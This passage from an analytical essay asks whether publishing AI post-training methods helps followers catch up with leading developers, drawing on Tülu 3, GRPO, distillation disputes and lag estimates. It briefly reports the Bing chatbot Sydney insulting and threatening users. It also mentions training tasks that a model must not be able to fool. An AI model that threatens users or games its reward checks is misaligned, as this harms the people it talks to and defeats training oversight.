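| Qwen 2.5 Math | 7 billion | 56.4 | 86.3 |
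| Llama 3.1 (larger) | 70 billion | 53.7 | 91.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 49.4 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (smaller) | 8 billion | 31.5 | 76.2 |

Base models post-trained on identical data scored from 31.5 to 56.4 on MATH. The highest score came from one of the smallest models, which Alibaba had trained on a lot of mathematical text before any post-training. A follower that copies a recipe exactly will still get poor results if its base model is weak.

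The data also matters. When Lambert and colleagues removed the mathematics examples from the supervised data for the 8-billion-parameter model, its score on MATH fell from 31.5 to 23.5. They had used GPT-4o to write new problems and solutions for many of their examples, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write Python programs. A group that wanted to cover a different skill would have to get its own examples from a strong model or from people.

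Computing power is less of an obstacle for the simpler stages. Supervised fine-tuning of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 took six hours on 32 H100 processors, and the 70-billion-parameter version took 50 hours on 64 processors, or 3,200 processor-hours. But one run is seldom enough. Three runs of the larger model that differed only in their random starting conditions had average scores ranging from 70.0 to 72.6, a wider gap than the one between the finished Tülu 3 and Meta's model.

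Reasoning models need much more compute for post-training than InstructGPT did. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute took about 56 days to train and evaluate its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,024 H100 processors, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Post-training took about nine of those days, or 16%. This is a much larger share than for InstructGPT, though the comparison is loose because the nine days include repeated trial runs. The institute needed those trials because theory gives little guidance on how to set up reinforcement learning for a particular base model. The final reinforcement learning runs took about five days, including at least one day lost to instability.

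This budget omits what may be the largest expense, generating synthetic training data. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that went into Olmo 3, reports that this took about 4.9 million processor-hours. That is more than three times the 1.4 million or so in the 56-day schedule, although the institute generated the data on a different and slower type of processor. Some of the processor time went into sorting prompts for reinforcement learning, because a model learns little from problems it already solves nearly every time. A follower that has only the paper must repeat this work, but downloading the finished data avoids most of it, so publishing a dataset can help a follower considerably more than publishing the method alone.

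Engineering skill is the hardest of these to measure. Lambert and colleagues found that their program produced worse models than other programs given the same data, and traced much of the gap to the way a widely used software library averaged the training loss. They published the problem and their solution. Teams that work in the open share this kind of practical knowledge, which short descriptions of methods usually leave out.

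### GRPO and the direction of copying

Methods also travel from followers to everyone else. DeepSeek published group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, in early 2024. The algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT trains an additional model to predict how well an answer is likely to score, so that the program can tell whether a given answer was better or worse than expected. With large language models this additional model takes up a lot of memory. GRPO replaces it with a comparison among several answers to the same prompt. If the answers score r₁, r₂ and so on, the advantage of answer i is

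Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and is right twice, with a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight attempts are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

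DeepSeek used GRPO for V3 and its reasoning model R1. Alibaba adopted it for its Qwen3 models in 2025, and the Allen Institute based the reinforcement learning in Olmo 3 on it, with modifications that other groups had published since. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed whether they use GRPO. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites GRPO as an example of an innovation from developers with less computing power, and points out that the big companies still follow the academic literature.

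Neither DPO nor GRPO came from the leading developer. If that developer had stopped publishing in 2023, this would not have directly prevented either method, although both build on published work on RLHF.

### Who publishes now

In 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic described their post-training in enough detail for others to repeat it. Leading US companies have since disclosed far less about their recipes. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues checked Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and found that none of the top 50 models had publicly available post-training data.

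Chinese developers have published much more, but mainly methods and weights. DeepSeek has described its algorithms at length and lets anyone download its models, but it discloses very little about its data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives the company zero for both disclosing which public datasets it used and providing information about its web crawling. Complete recipes, including the data, come mostly from nonprofit and academic groups such as the Allen Institute and the Swiss team behind Apertus.

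Companies also change their release policies. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases and that Meta, long the main American advocate of open weights, had been backing away from open releases, though it apparently still planned to open its next models eventually. Baidu had moved towards open releases after the success of DeepSeek's R1. For premise 2, this means that if the leading US companies decided to withhold their recipes, it would change less today than it would have in 2022, because they already withhold most of them and followers have other sources.

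### Distillation needs no paper

A follower can also learn by distilling a leader's model, even if the leader publishes no methods. The follower needs access to the model, either as a paying customer or through open weights, but doesn't need to know how the leader trained it. A developer with good data of its own can instead apply a published method without using the leader's model.

Followers often combine published methods with output from a leading developer's model. Zephyr used a published method with ratings from GPT-4, and Tülu 3 did much the same with answers from GPT-4o. When critics of publication cite such models as evidence, part of the effect they point to therefore comes from selling access. Even if OpenAI had published none of its papers on RLHF, a follower with access to GPT-4 could have fine-tuned on its answers and obtained a reasonable chat model. If OpenAI had published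 the papers but sold no access to its models, Hugging Face would have needed another source for the conversations and ratings used to train Zephyr.

The dispute about distillation became public in February 2026, when Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models and improve their own. The accusation, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), concerned breaches of Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions. Anthropic described distillation itself as a legitimate method that companies routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models. By October, Anthropic's accusations covered at least 44.8 million exchanges, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* by SCSP, a US think tank on technology and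 national security. Anthropic attributed the largest share to operators connected with Alibaba. These are one company's figures about its competitors, and the number of exchanges is weak evidence of how much a model improved.

Reuters then examined more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation has moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In one 2024 case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train a model from Alibaba's Qwen series. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on whoever makes the next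 advance.

### How much distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have come closer to American ones. Two people who know the Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The capability scores of the two countries' best models cannot settle this, because they do not separate what Chinese developers achieved themselves from what they gained by distillation. SCSP accepts this limitation, although it favours stronger measures against unauthorised distillation.

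The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports that Anthropic, in a policy paper of May 2026, attributed Chinese developers' ability to stay close to distillation and to access to American computing power, including smuggled chips. The company did not list published methods as a cause. This suggests that it considers publication a smaller problem, but the evidence is weak because Anthropic has reasons to stress causes that the government can act on, and it publishes alignment research itself.

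Epoch AI has tried to estimate how much computation distillation saves. DeepSeek had trained several smaller Qwen models on answers from R1. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1, while a version with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. The apparent saving was a factor of a hundred or more on some mathematics tests but only several-fold on a test of science questions, so a single benchmark can be badly misleading. Using many benchmarks, Epoch AI tentatively concluded that distillation can give a several-fold saving.

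That conclusion rests on two rough comparisons. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with about a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so a factor of six is the upper limit on what distillation contributed. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, and people comparing the answers of GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. Neither token counts nor parameter counts convert neatly into computation. Epoch AI also doubts that distillation could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power.

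Distillation requires little text. Epoch AI calculates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have collected around 100 billion from Claude. A leader can limit distillation by keeping its best model to itself or selling it only to selected customers, but not by withholding papers.

Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, thinks that people greatly overrate distillation. He believes that answers from a stronger model mainly give a developer a convenient starting point, and that the large gains in capability come afterwards, from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model learns from its own attempts at a problem. DeepSeek showed that this starting point is unnecessary by training R1-Zero, a version of its reasoning model, with reinforcement learning directly from a base model. The result was less polished and the training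 less efficient, but it worked. Millidge adds that American companies spend billions of dollars on experts who write solutions to difficult tasks, and that Chinese developers could hire experts too if they lost access to American models, but use distillation because it is cheaper.

Zyphra also trains on other models' outputs, so Millidge has direct experience of the practice and a stake in it. Epoch AI's assessment agrees with his main point, that a developer needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to produce a model that reasons well across many kinds of task. They differ mostly over how much the head start from distillation is worth. R1-Zero shows that a developer can do without distillation, but it doesn't show how many months the developer would lose, which is what matters for lead time.

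Millidge thinks the real difficulty lies in the training tasks. A developer needs many different tasks, graded by programs that seldom make mistakes and that the model cannot fool. It also needs software that can train on a long stream of attempts while keeping the model being trained close to the one that produced them. Neither an algorithm such as GRPO nor millions of answers from Claude would provide these.

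## Whether followers would have found the methods anyway

DeepSeek trained its V3 model with AI feedback after Anthropic had published the idea, but it might have developed something similar without Anthropic. Premise 2 depends on how much sooner followers got the methods because leaders published them.

### Publication's effect in months

For a given method and a given follower,

effect of publication = date the follower would have had the method without the paper − date it had the method with the paper

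A follower has a method once it can train a competitive model with that method, usually well after its researchers have read the paper.

Suppose a leader publishes a method in month 0 and a follower has it working in month 9. Suppose also that, without the paper, the follower's own researchers would have worked it out by month 20. Publication then gave the follower the method 20 − 9 = 11 months earlier.

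Without the leader's paper, a follower would get the method by whichever other route was fastest. If a university would have published an equivalent method in month 4 anyway, the follower would have had it nine months later, in month 13. The leader's paper then brought the method forward by only 4 months, from month 13 to month 9. Hiring one of the leader's engineers could reduce the paper's effect in the same way. A weak base model could also reduce it. If the follower has no model worth post-training until month 18, the paper brings its use of the method forward by only 2 months, from month 20 to month 18.

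The speed at which followers adopt a published method shows only when they started using it with the paper available. Nobody can observe when they would have found the method without the paper, and most of the disagreement about RLHF is over how to estimate that date.

### Christiano and Habryka on RLHF

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, published two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano (2023) defended the RLHF work he did at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disputed the defence in a long exchange of comments.

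Christiano and Habryka disagreed first about the commercial value of RLHF. Christiano wrote that it was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought that imitating good answers worked nearly as well and that developers could fix the most obvious problems with cruder tricks. This baffled Habryka, because ChatGPT had recently come out and in his view differed little from GPT-3 except for RLHF. He had argued for two years that RLHF was removing a bottleneck to selling language models, and he took ChatGPT's success as confirmation.

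Christiano replied that the model behind ChatGPT, GPT-3.5, was much more capable than GPT-3. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to its chat format, easy access, and the surprise of people who had not noticed how good language models had become. OpenAI sold developers two versions of GPT-3.5, one trained with supervised fine-tuning and one with RLHF, and the comparisons he had seen showed a real but modest difference. He expected that a ChatGPT trained only to imitate good conversations would have had about the same impact.

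Habryka doubted that OpenAI could have written suitable conversations so easily. RLHF lets a developer train a model towards almost any goal that people can judge, including avoiding the offensive statements that had embarrassed the makers of earlier chatbots. Christiano thought those chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were much weaker.

John Schulman, who led ChatGPT's development at OpenAI, gave an account in 2024 that falls between these two positions. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether an outsider could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman said that an outsider with access to GPT-3.5 could have come fairly close, but not by training once on human-written answers, because a model has trouble fitting answers that it might never produce itself. The outsider would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's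 own outputs, a process he described as closer to reinforcement learning, and the work would have been "non-trivial". He also said that another instruction-following model, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning and released shortly before ChatGPT, would have come decently close to ChatGPT if placed in a chat window. That model drew much less attention, which supports Christiano's view that the format mattered a great deal.

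### Would someone else have done it?

Christiano thought that other developers were increasingly certain to adopt RLHF as models improved. He thought Schulman, for example, would have done RLHF or something equally good, because Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3. Schulman gave Patel the same timing for that turn. Christiano argued that if the field had never adopted RLHF, it would most likely have been because some cruder method worked just as well, in which case followers would have lost little.

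Habryka was unconvinced by the example, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have dropped the work if someone had persuaded him that it mainly helped to sell models. He wanted an example of an organisation with no ties to the original group developing RLHF. Apart from Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded, he knew of no developer focused on capabilities that had built its own RLHF system before ChatGPT. He thought the others had had plenty of time to do so, since OpenAI had released GPT-3 a year and a half before ChatGPT. The gap was actually almost two and a half years.

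This is good evidence that independent discovery was not imminent, but it also creates a problem for premise 2. The original RLHF paper had been public since 2017, and OpenAI had completed its first language-model version in 2019. If commercially minded developers still had no RLHF system in late 2022, five years of publication alone had not led them to build one. A product that millions of people used probably changed their minds. The papers could still have saved them time once they wanted the method, because a company starting in December 2022 could read how OpenAI had done it. Christiano had hoped to have RLHF working on language models by the first half of 2018, but the project ran well past that, partly because the team had to build the software for training such models at scale.

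The developers that had RLHF early often employed people who had worked on it. Geoffrey Irving, who had built OpenAI's first team for fine-tuning language models on human feedback, moved to DeepMind, which had already taken part in the 2017 RLHF work. Publication therefore probably made almost no difference to Anthropic and DeepMind.

Habryka also recalled that people who worked on RLHF had earlier argued to him that it might well not happen without them, not that others would do the same work anyway. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that RLHF was bound to come, because work that others would have done anyway does little good as well as little harm. Christiano replied that he had always expected someone to develop RLHF eventually, and that doing it early let researchers start sooner on the harder problems that follow. He conceded that much of this later work had not gone well on models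 of GPT-3's size, so they might have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime. He called this the most compelling argument against the value of his work.

Christiano also argued that, even if withholding RLHF did delay others, people would go on underestimating what language models could do. When they found out, investment and progress would jump, and researchers would have less time to react. He thought this would cancel most of the benefit of the delay, particularly because he expected the most effective safety work to happen on models close to the dangerous level.

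Something similar could happen to a single follower. A company that lacks a post-training method can still build larger base models, and when it learns the method, it gets the whole gain at once. Withholding the method therefore gives the leader extra time only until the method gets out, and the follower need not have fallen behind in anything else by then.

### From $10 billion to a few weeks

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of additional investment, by raising OpenAI's value and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed most of this effect to RLHF. Christiano found the figure unreasonable. He argued that people had underestimated language models and would have realized this by the time GPT-4 came out, so ChatGPT had mostly made spending happen sooner. He also objected that if every important event in AI were credited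 this generously, the total would far exceed the variation in investment to be explained.

Habryka then showed his arithmetic. He guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be between $200 billion and $500 billion, that it could vary by about half from year to year, and that about half of this variation depended on how well products did:

$200 billion × 0.5 × 0.5 = $50 billion

$500 billion × 0.5 × 0.5 = $125 billion

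ChatGPT would have to account for between 8% and 20% of that to be worth $10 billion, which seemed plausible to Habryka for the biggest AI product in years. Another commenter thought the totals were inflated and put the large technology companies' combined spending nearer $50 billion. But Christiano accepted the claim once he saw how broadly Habryka defined investment, since $10 billion was only 2% to 5% of Habryka's total.

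Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about how much the new investment would speed up AI progress. Christiano estimated that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka thought the new money went more directly towards building general AI than most AI spending did, making each dollar perhaps three to five times as effective. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race. The multipliers are guesses, and neither of them had a model of how investment turns into progress.

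In a footnote he added long afterwards, Christiano made a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 might have put him among the hundred people who did most to speed up AI, though not among the top ten. He thought the work had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

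All these estimates concern the speed of the whole field, not the lead. Habryka's one worry about the lead was that ChatGPT had drawn more companies into the race and that Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the existing leaders. But that was a consequence of releasing a product, and investors would have seen the same ChatGPT if OpenAI had published nothing about RLHF.

### Sydney as a test of imitation

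In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, internally called Sydney, to its search engine Bing. It ran on an OpenAI model, and in long conversations it insulted and threatened some users. Habryka saw this as the experiment he and Christiano had lacked, in which a large company trains a strong model without RLHF and releases it to the public.

The idea that Microsoft had skipped RLHF came from the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, who suggested that Sydney was an early GPT-4 that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned on sample conversations. The programmer Simon Willison, in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT*, passed on Branwen's guess that Microsoft skipped RLHF because OpenAI would not share its years of user feedback and the data from its paid contractors. Habryka concluded from this that RLHF determined whether a company could sell its product.

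Some later evidence supports Branwen. The Wall Street Journal reported that the chatbot used an unreleased version of GPT-4, and that OpenAI had warned Microsoft it needed more training to reduce inaccurate or bizarre responses. On 1 March Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of Bing, said that the chatbot's new modes used differently fine-tuned models and RLHF. Branwen inferred that the original had not used RLHF. But "more training" may not mean RLHF, and Parakhin's statement about the new modes doesn't establish how Microsoft had trained the original.

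An article in Communications of the ACM gave other possible explanations for Sydney. One was that Microsoft had put an existing RLHF model on top of a newer language model and found that this did not work. The article also listed suggestions from the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, including that Microsoft had switched off a filter during the limited release to learn what could go wrong, or had expected careful prompting to be enough.

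Even if Microsoft did leave out RLHF, Sydney differed from ChatGPT in other ways, including its underlying model and its ability to read web pages, among them articles about its own misbehaviour. Parakhin said that in long conversations Sydney confused who had said what and began continuing the user's side of an argument. Microsoft's quickest fix was to limit conversations to a few turns. Christiano thought Microsoft had just done the supervised training badly. Sydney repeated itself heavily, while OpenAI's supervised version of GPT-3.5 and an early version of Google's chatbot LaMDA did not, even though neither had used RLHF. Habryka thought poor data was a possible explanation, but offered to bet that Sydney would keep failing much worse than ChatGPT if Microsoft relied only on more supervised training.

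OpenAI's comparison for InstructGPT is more controlled because it used the same base model with and without RLHF. Contractors preferred the RLHF version 73% of the time. However, the comparison measured quality on customers' ordinary requests, and as Branwen pointed out, a modest average difference on such requests may hide a large one when users try to provoke the model. A company worried about its reputation cares how the model responds to those users, so Sydney remains relevant, but Sydney is weak evidence about what competent supervised training could have achieved.

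Sydney also complicates the case for withholding papers. OpenAI had described its RLHF recipe almost a year before Bing's chatbot appeared. If Branwen was right, Microsoft had ample money, OpenAI's own model and a published recipe, but still launched the chatbot without RLHF because it lacked feedback data, time or both.

### FLAN and T0

Other groups reached part of the InstructGPT recipe independently. In September 2021, four months before OpenAI announced InstructGPT, Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google described instruction tuning in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). They took 62 existing datasets for tasks such as translation and answering questions about a passage, and wrote ten templates for each that phrased the task as an instruction. They fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on the combined data. To check whether it had learned to follow instructions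 in general, they tested it only on types of task left out of its training. The model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither was given worked examples in the prompt.

A month later a collaboration of universities and companies released T0, described in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021). Its prompts came from a public collection written by 36 contributors at 24 institutions in eight countries, and the collaboration released both the prompts and the models. T0 had 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as GPT-3, and matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets for types of task T0 had not been trained on. The paper describes FLAN as concurrent work, and neither project trained on human preferences.

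The InstructGPT paper had almost no effect on whether followers found supervised instruction tuning, because they could already read two descriptions of the technique and download one group's models.

OpenAI measured how much of InstructGPT's usefulness this independent work would have provided. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the largest GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN's data and another on about a million from T0's. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version in 78% of comparisons and to the T0 version in 79%. Both versions improved on plain GPT-3, but only to about the level GPT-3 reached with a good prompt. They also did worse than the model OpenAI had trained by supervised fine-tuning on its own demonstrations.

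That last result means some of InstructGPT's advantage came from data. FLAN and T0 relied on academic datasets, which mostly contain tasks that a program can score, while OpenAI's customers mostly wanted help with open-ended writing. OpenAI had requests from customers and paid people to answer them. Another company could have done the same without reading about reinforcement learning, although it would have needed customers or a good guess at what customers would want.

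The RLHF papers could therefore have saved followers time mainly on the human-feedback stage. There is no comparable independent project from which to estimate when followers would have had that stage without OpenAI.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

OpenAI published less about its first reasoning model, o1. When it released a preview in September 2024, it said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length before answering, but did not publish a recipe. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, about four months later, in January 2025. According to Epoch AI, several other developers also produced reasoning models within months of o1, and DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on at least some benchmarks.

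If OpenAI had published its full method with the preview in September, DeepSeek could have released R1 at most four months earlier. The gain would probably have been smaller, because DeepSeek would still have had to train the model. Epoch AI uses three months as an illustrative length for a new training run. On that assumption, R1 could have appeared in December at the earliest, so OpenAI's decision not to publish delayed it by about a month at most.

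Despite the secrecy about o1's methods, R1 does not seem to have taken more computation to train than o1 either. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. These figures exclude experiments, where a follower without the recipe would need the most extra computation. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two other Chinese developers, use much more computation for experiments than for their final training runs, so what they learn from competitors has not eliminated their need to experiment.

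A working product can help followers by showing them that something is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, saying that once one developer has succeeded, others commit people and computation to the same goal. Its example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months despite limited public information. To prevent this, a leader would have to withhold the product as well as the paper, and give up the product's revenue.

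R1 is weaker evidence about RLHF. DeepSeek may have been working towards a reasoning model before it heard of o1, since it had published GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1, more than six months earlier. If so, the four months reflect how far it was already behind OpenAI rather than how long it took to reproduce an unpublished method. DeepSeek was also one of the strongest followers, and a less skilled developer might have gained much more from a published recipe. Finally, R1's training relied largely on automatic checks, whereas reproducing RLHF requires collecting human judgements first.

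DeepSeek also started from years of public research on reinforcement learning for language models, including OpenAI's. If OpenAI had kept RLHF secret from 2017 onwards, DeepSeek would have had to do more of that groundwork itself. The four months between o1 and R1 don't show how long that work would have taken.

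## Whether publication narrows the lead

DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI previewed o1. According to premise 3, gaps like this shrink when leaders publish, because followers gain more from the published methods than the leader does. Testing this requires measuring the lead and separating the effect of published methods from that of other factors, such as computing power and distillation.

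### How to count the months

The lead of closed models over open-weight models can reasonably be measured from more than one date. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks, GPT-5 has 150 points. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and open-weight models took more than eight months to pass it, when Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. But no closed model was much better than GPT-5 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro, with about 153 points, on 18 November 2025. Measured from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, the first closed model to score higher than Kimi K2.6, the lead was only five months.

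Epoch AI used the second way of counting for its May 2026 figure. For each day since the start of the year, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. This standard is lenient, because Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on resampled benchmark results and treated the open-weight model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the average gap rose to six months.

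Another estimate comes from the gap in points. The best open-weight model was 8 points behind on average, and Epoch AI found that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that pace, 8 points take

12 × 8 / 14 ≈ 6.9 months

The same index can thus give a lead of four, six or seven months, depending on the rule used to measure it. A report that the lead has shrunk by a month or two means little unless both measurements were made with the same rule.

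### Measured lags

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had been an average of 3.5 months behind since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Its later estimate of four months falls within that interval and used a different averaging method, so the difference between the two estimates is not evidence that the lead grew.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models were seven months behind on average from 2023 to late 2025, with a range from 4 to 14 months. The longest gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. This figure differs from the one for open-weight models, even though nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. Part of the difference comes from a stricter rule, under which two models count as equal only if their scores are within one point. American open-weight models probably explain another part. Meta's Llama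 3.1 405B, for example, was level with the best closed model in the summer of 2024.

Other estimates of the lag come from tests of particular skills. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in software and networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On simulated attacks with many steps, it matched a model almost seven months older. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, on Epoch AI's own cyber index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a test of visual reasoning, with questions about photographs of half-assembled furniture.

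| Followers | Skill | Period | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models | General | January to May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models | General | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models | Cyber | January to September 2025 | 6–10 | AISI |
| Open-weight models | Cyber | July 2026 | 4–7 | AISI |
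| Open-weight models | Cyber | October 2026 | 6–7 | Barry |
| Open-weight models | Visual reasoning | September 2026 | about 7 | Epoch AI |

### Why the figures disagree

The measured lead depends heavily on the choice of tests. On private tests, whose questions developers are not supposed to see, open-weight models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind closed models after DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. On public tests, they were only 4 to 6 months behind. These figures come from 17 benchmarks and count the months between the first closed model to reach a given score and the first open-weight model to do so. The most likely explanation for the difference is that developers of open-weight models train more heavily on tasks resembling the public tests, or fail to remove test questions from their training data. Another possibility is that the outside companies that often host open-weight models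 for private tests install them incorrectly, which can lower their scores.

Measured lags also depend on release dates, and companies finish models long before they release them. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public 218 days after it finished training the model. The paper estimates a delay of 114 days for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, assuming that training of the related Mythos model ended in mid-February 2026. By that estimate, a follower that matched Fable 5 four months after its release would be almost eight months behind what Anthropic had internally. Followers have unreleased models too, so the true difference is probably smaller.

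A developer can also match one ability of a leading model without matching the whole model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 can build complete software exploits without human help. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic calls the first model able to do this. This is compatible with Barry's longer lag, because GLM-5.3 may have the ability but be worse at it than Mythos Preview. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had similarly judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

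None of these comparisons includes the leader's closest followers, other American companies. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the ECI in October 2026, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon behind them at 166 points. A leader in this group may be only weeks ahead of its nearest competitor, however far behind the open-weight models are. Its competitors are also best able to use a published method quickly, because they already have strong base models, ample computing power and experienced engineers.

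### Whether the lead is shrinking

Cloutier and colleagues, who work with the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue that the time followers need to catch up halves with each period of AI development. They divide recent history into periods of early scaling, reasoning and agents, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open-weight models took to match an early closed model from each period. In the reasoning period, an updated version of R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months, about half the time open-weight models had needed to match GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the current period, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six.

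This trend rests on only three periods, and the last step is smaller than a halving. A drop from 8.5 months to 4.8 is 44%, and a drop to six months is 29%. Most of the benchmarks are also public. Moonshot's Kimi K3 outscores Claude Fable 5 on the SemiAnalysis tests, but Cloutier and colleagues prefer Fable for their own work.

Faster progress at the top could also explain much of the decline. Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score rises by 14 points a year with reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. A follower that stays 8 points behind the leader would have a lag of 16 months at the slower pace and about 7 months at the faster one.

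On both private and public tests, the gap between the leader and its followers was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. AISI found a narrower gap in cyber skills in 2026 than in 2025, while Epoch AI's general index shows no clear change. This evidence does not establish that followers have been gaining on the leader overall, let alone because of published methods.

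News reports often give the lag of Chinese models behind American ones as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was around 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These percentages cannot be converted into months. If the leader scores 96% on a test and the follower 93%, the follower may need two months to gain the last three points, or more than a year.

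### The condition for narrowing

A published method narrows the lead only if it helps the follower more than the leader. A simple model makes this precise. Effective compute is the computation used to train a model, multiplied by the gain from better methods. If the leader's effective compute is L, the follower's is F, and effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor of g each year, then

lag in months = 12 × ln(L / F) / ln(g)

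The formula gives the number of months since the leader had as much effective compute as the follower has now. Suppose the frontier grows tenfold a year and the leader has three times the follower's effective compute. The lag is

12 × ln(3) / ln(10) ≈ 5.7 months

If a university publishes a method that doubles the effective compute of both developers, the ratio is still 3 and the lag is still 5.7 months. Suppose instead that the method belongs to the leader, is worth a factor of 1.5, and accounts for part of the leader's threefold advantage. When the leader publishes it, the follower gains 1.5 and the leader gains nothing, because it was already using the method. The ratio falls to 2, and the lag to

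12 × ln(2) / ln(10) ≈ 3.6 months

Publication has narrowed the lead by about two months. This effect lasts only until the follower would have had the method anyway, so premise 3 depends on premise 2.

The same formula gives a rough idea of which methods are worth withholding. If a refinement raises the follower's effective compute by 10% and leaves the leader's unchanged, the lag shortens by half a month. Training with verifiable rewards, for which Epoch AI's central estimate was a tenfold gain, would extend a leader's lead by 12 months for as long as nobody else had it. OpenAI had that advantage over DeepSeek for only about four months.

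Faster growth also shortens the lag. If the ratio stays at 3 but growth is 20-fold a year instead of 10-fold, the lag falls from 5.7 months to 4.4. The model is crude, since it treats capability as one number and assumes that both developers grow at the same rate. The 10-fold growth rate is an example rather than a measured value.

### Copying in both directions

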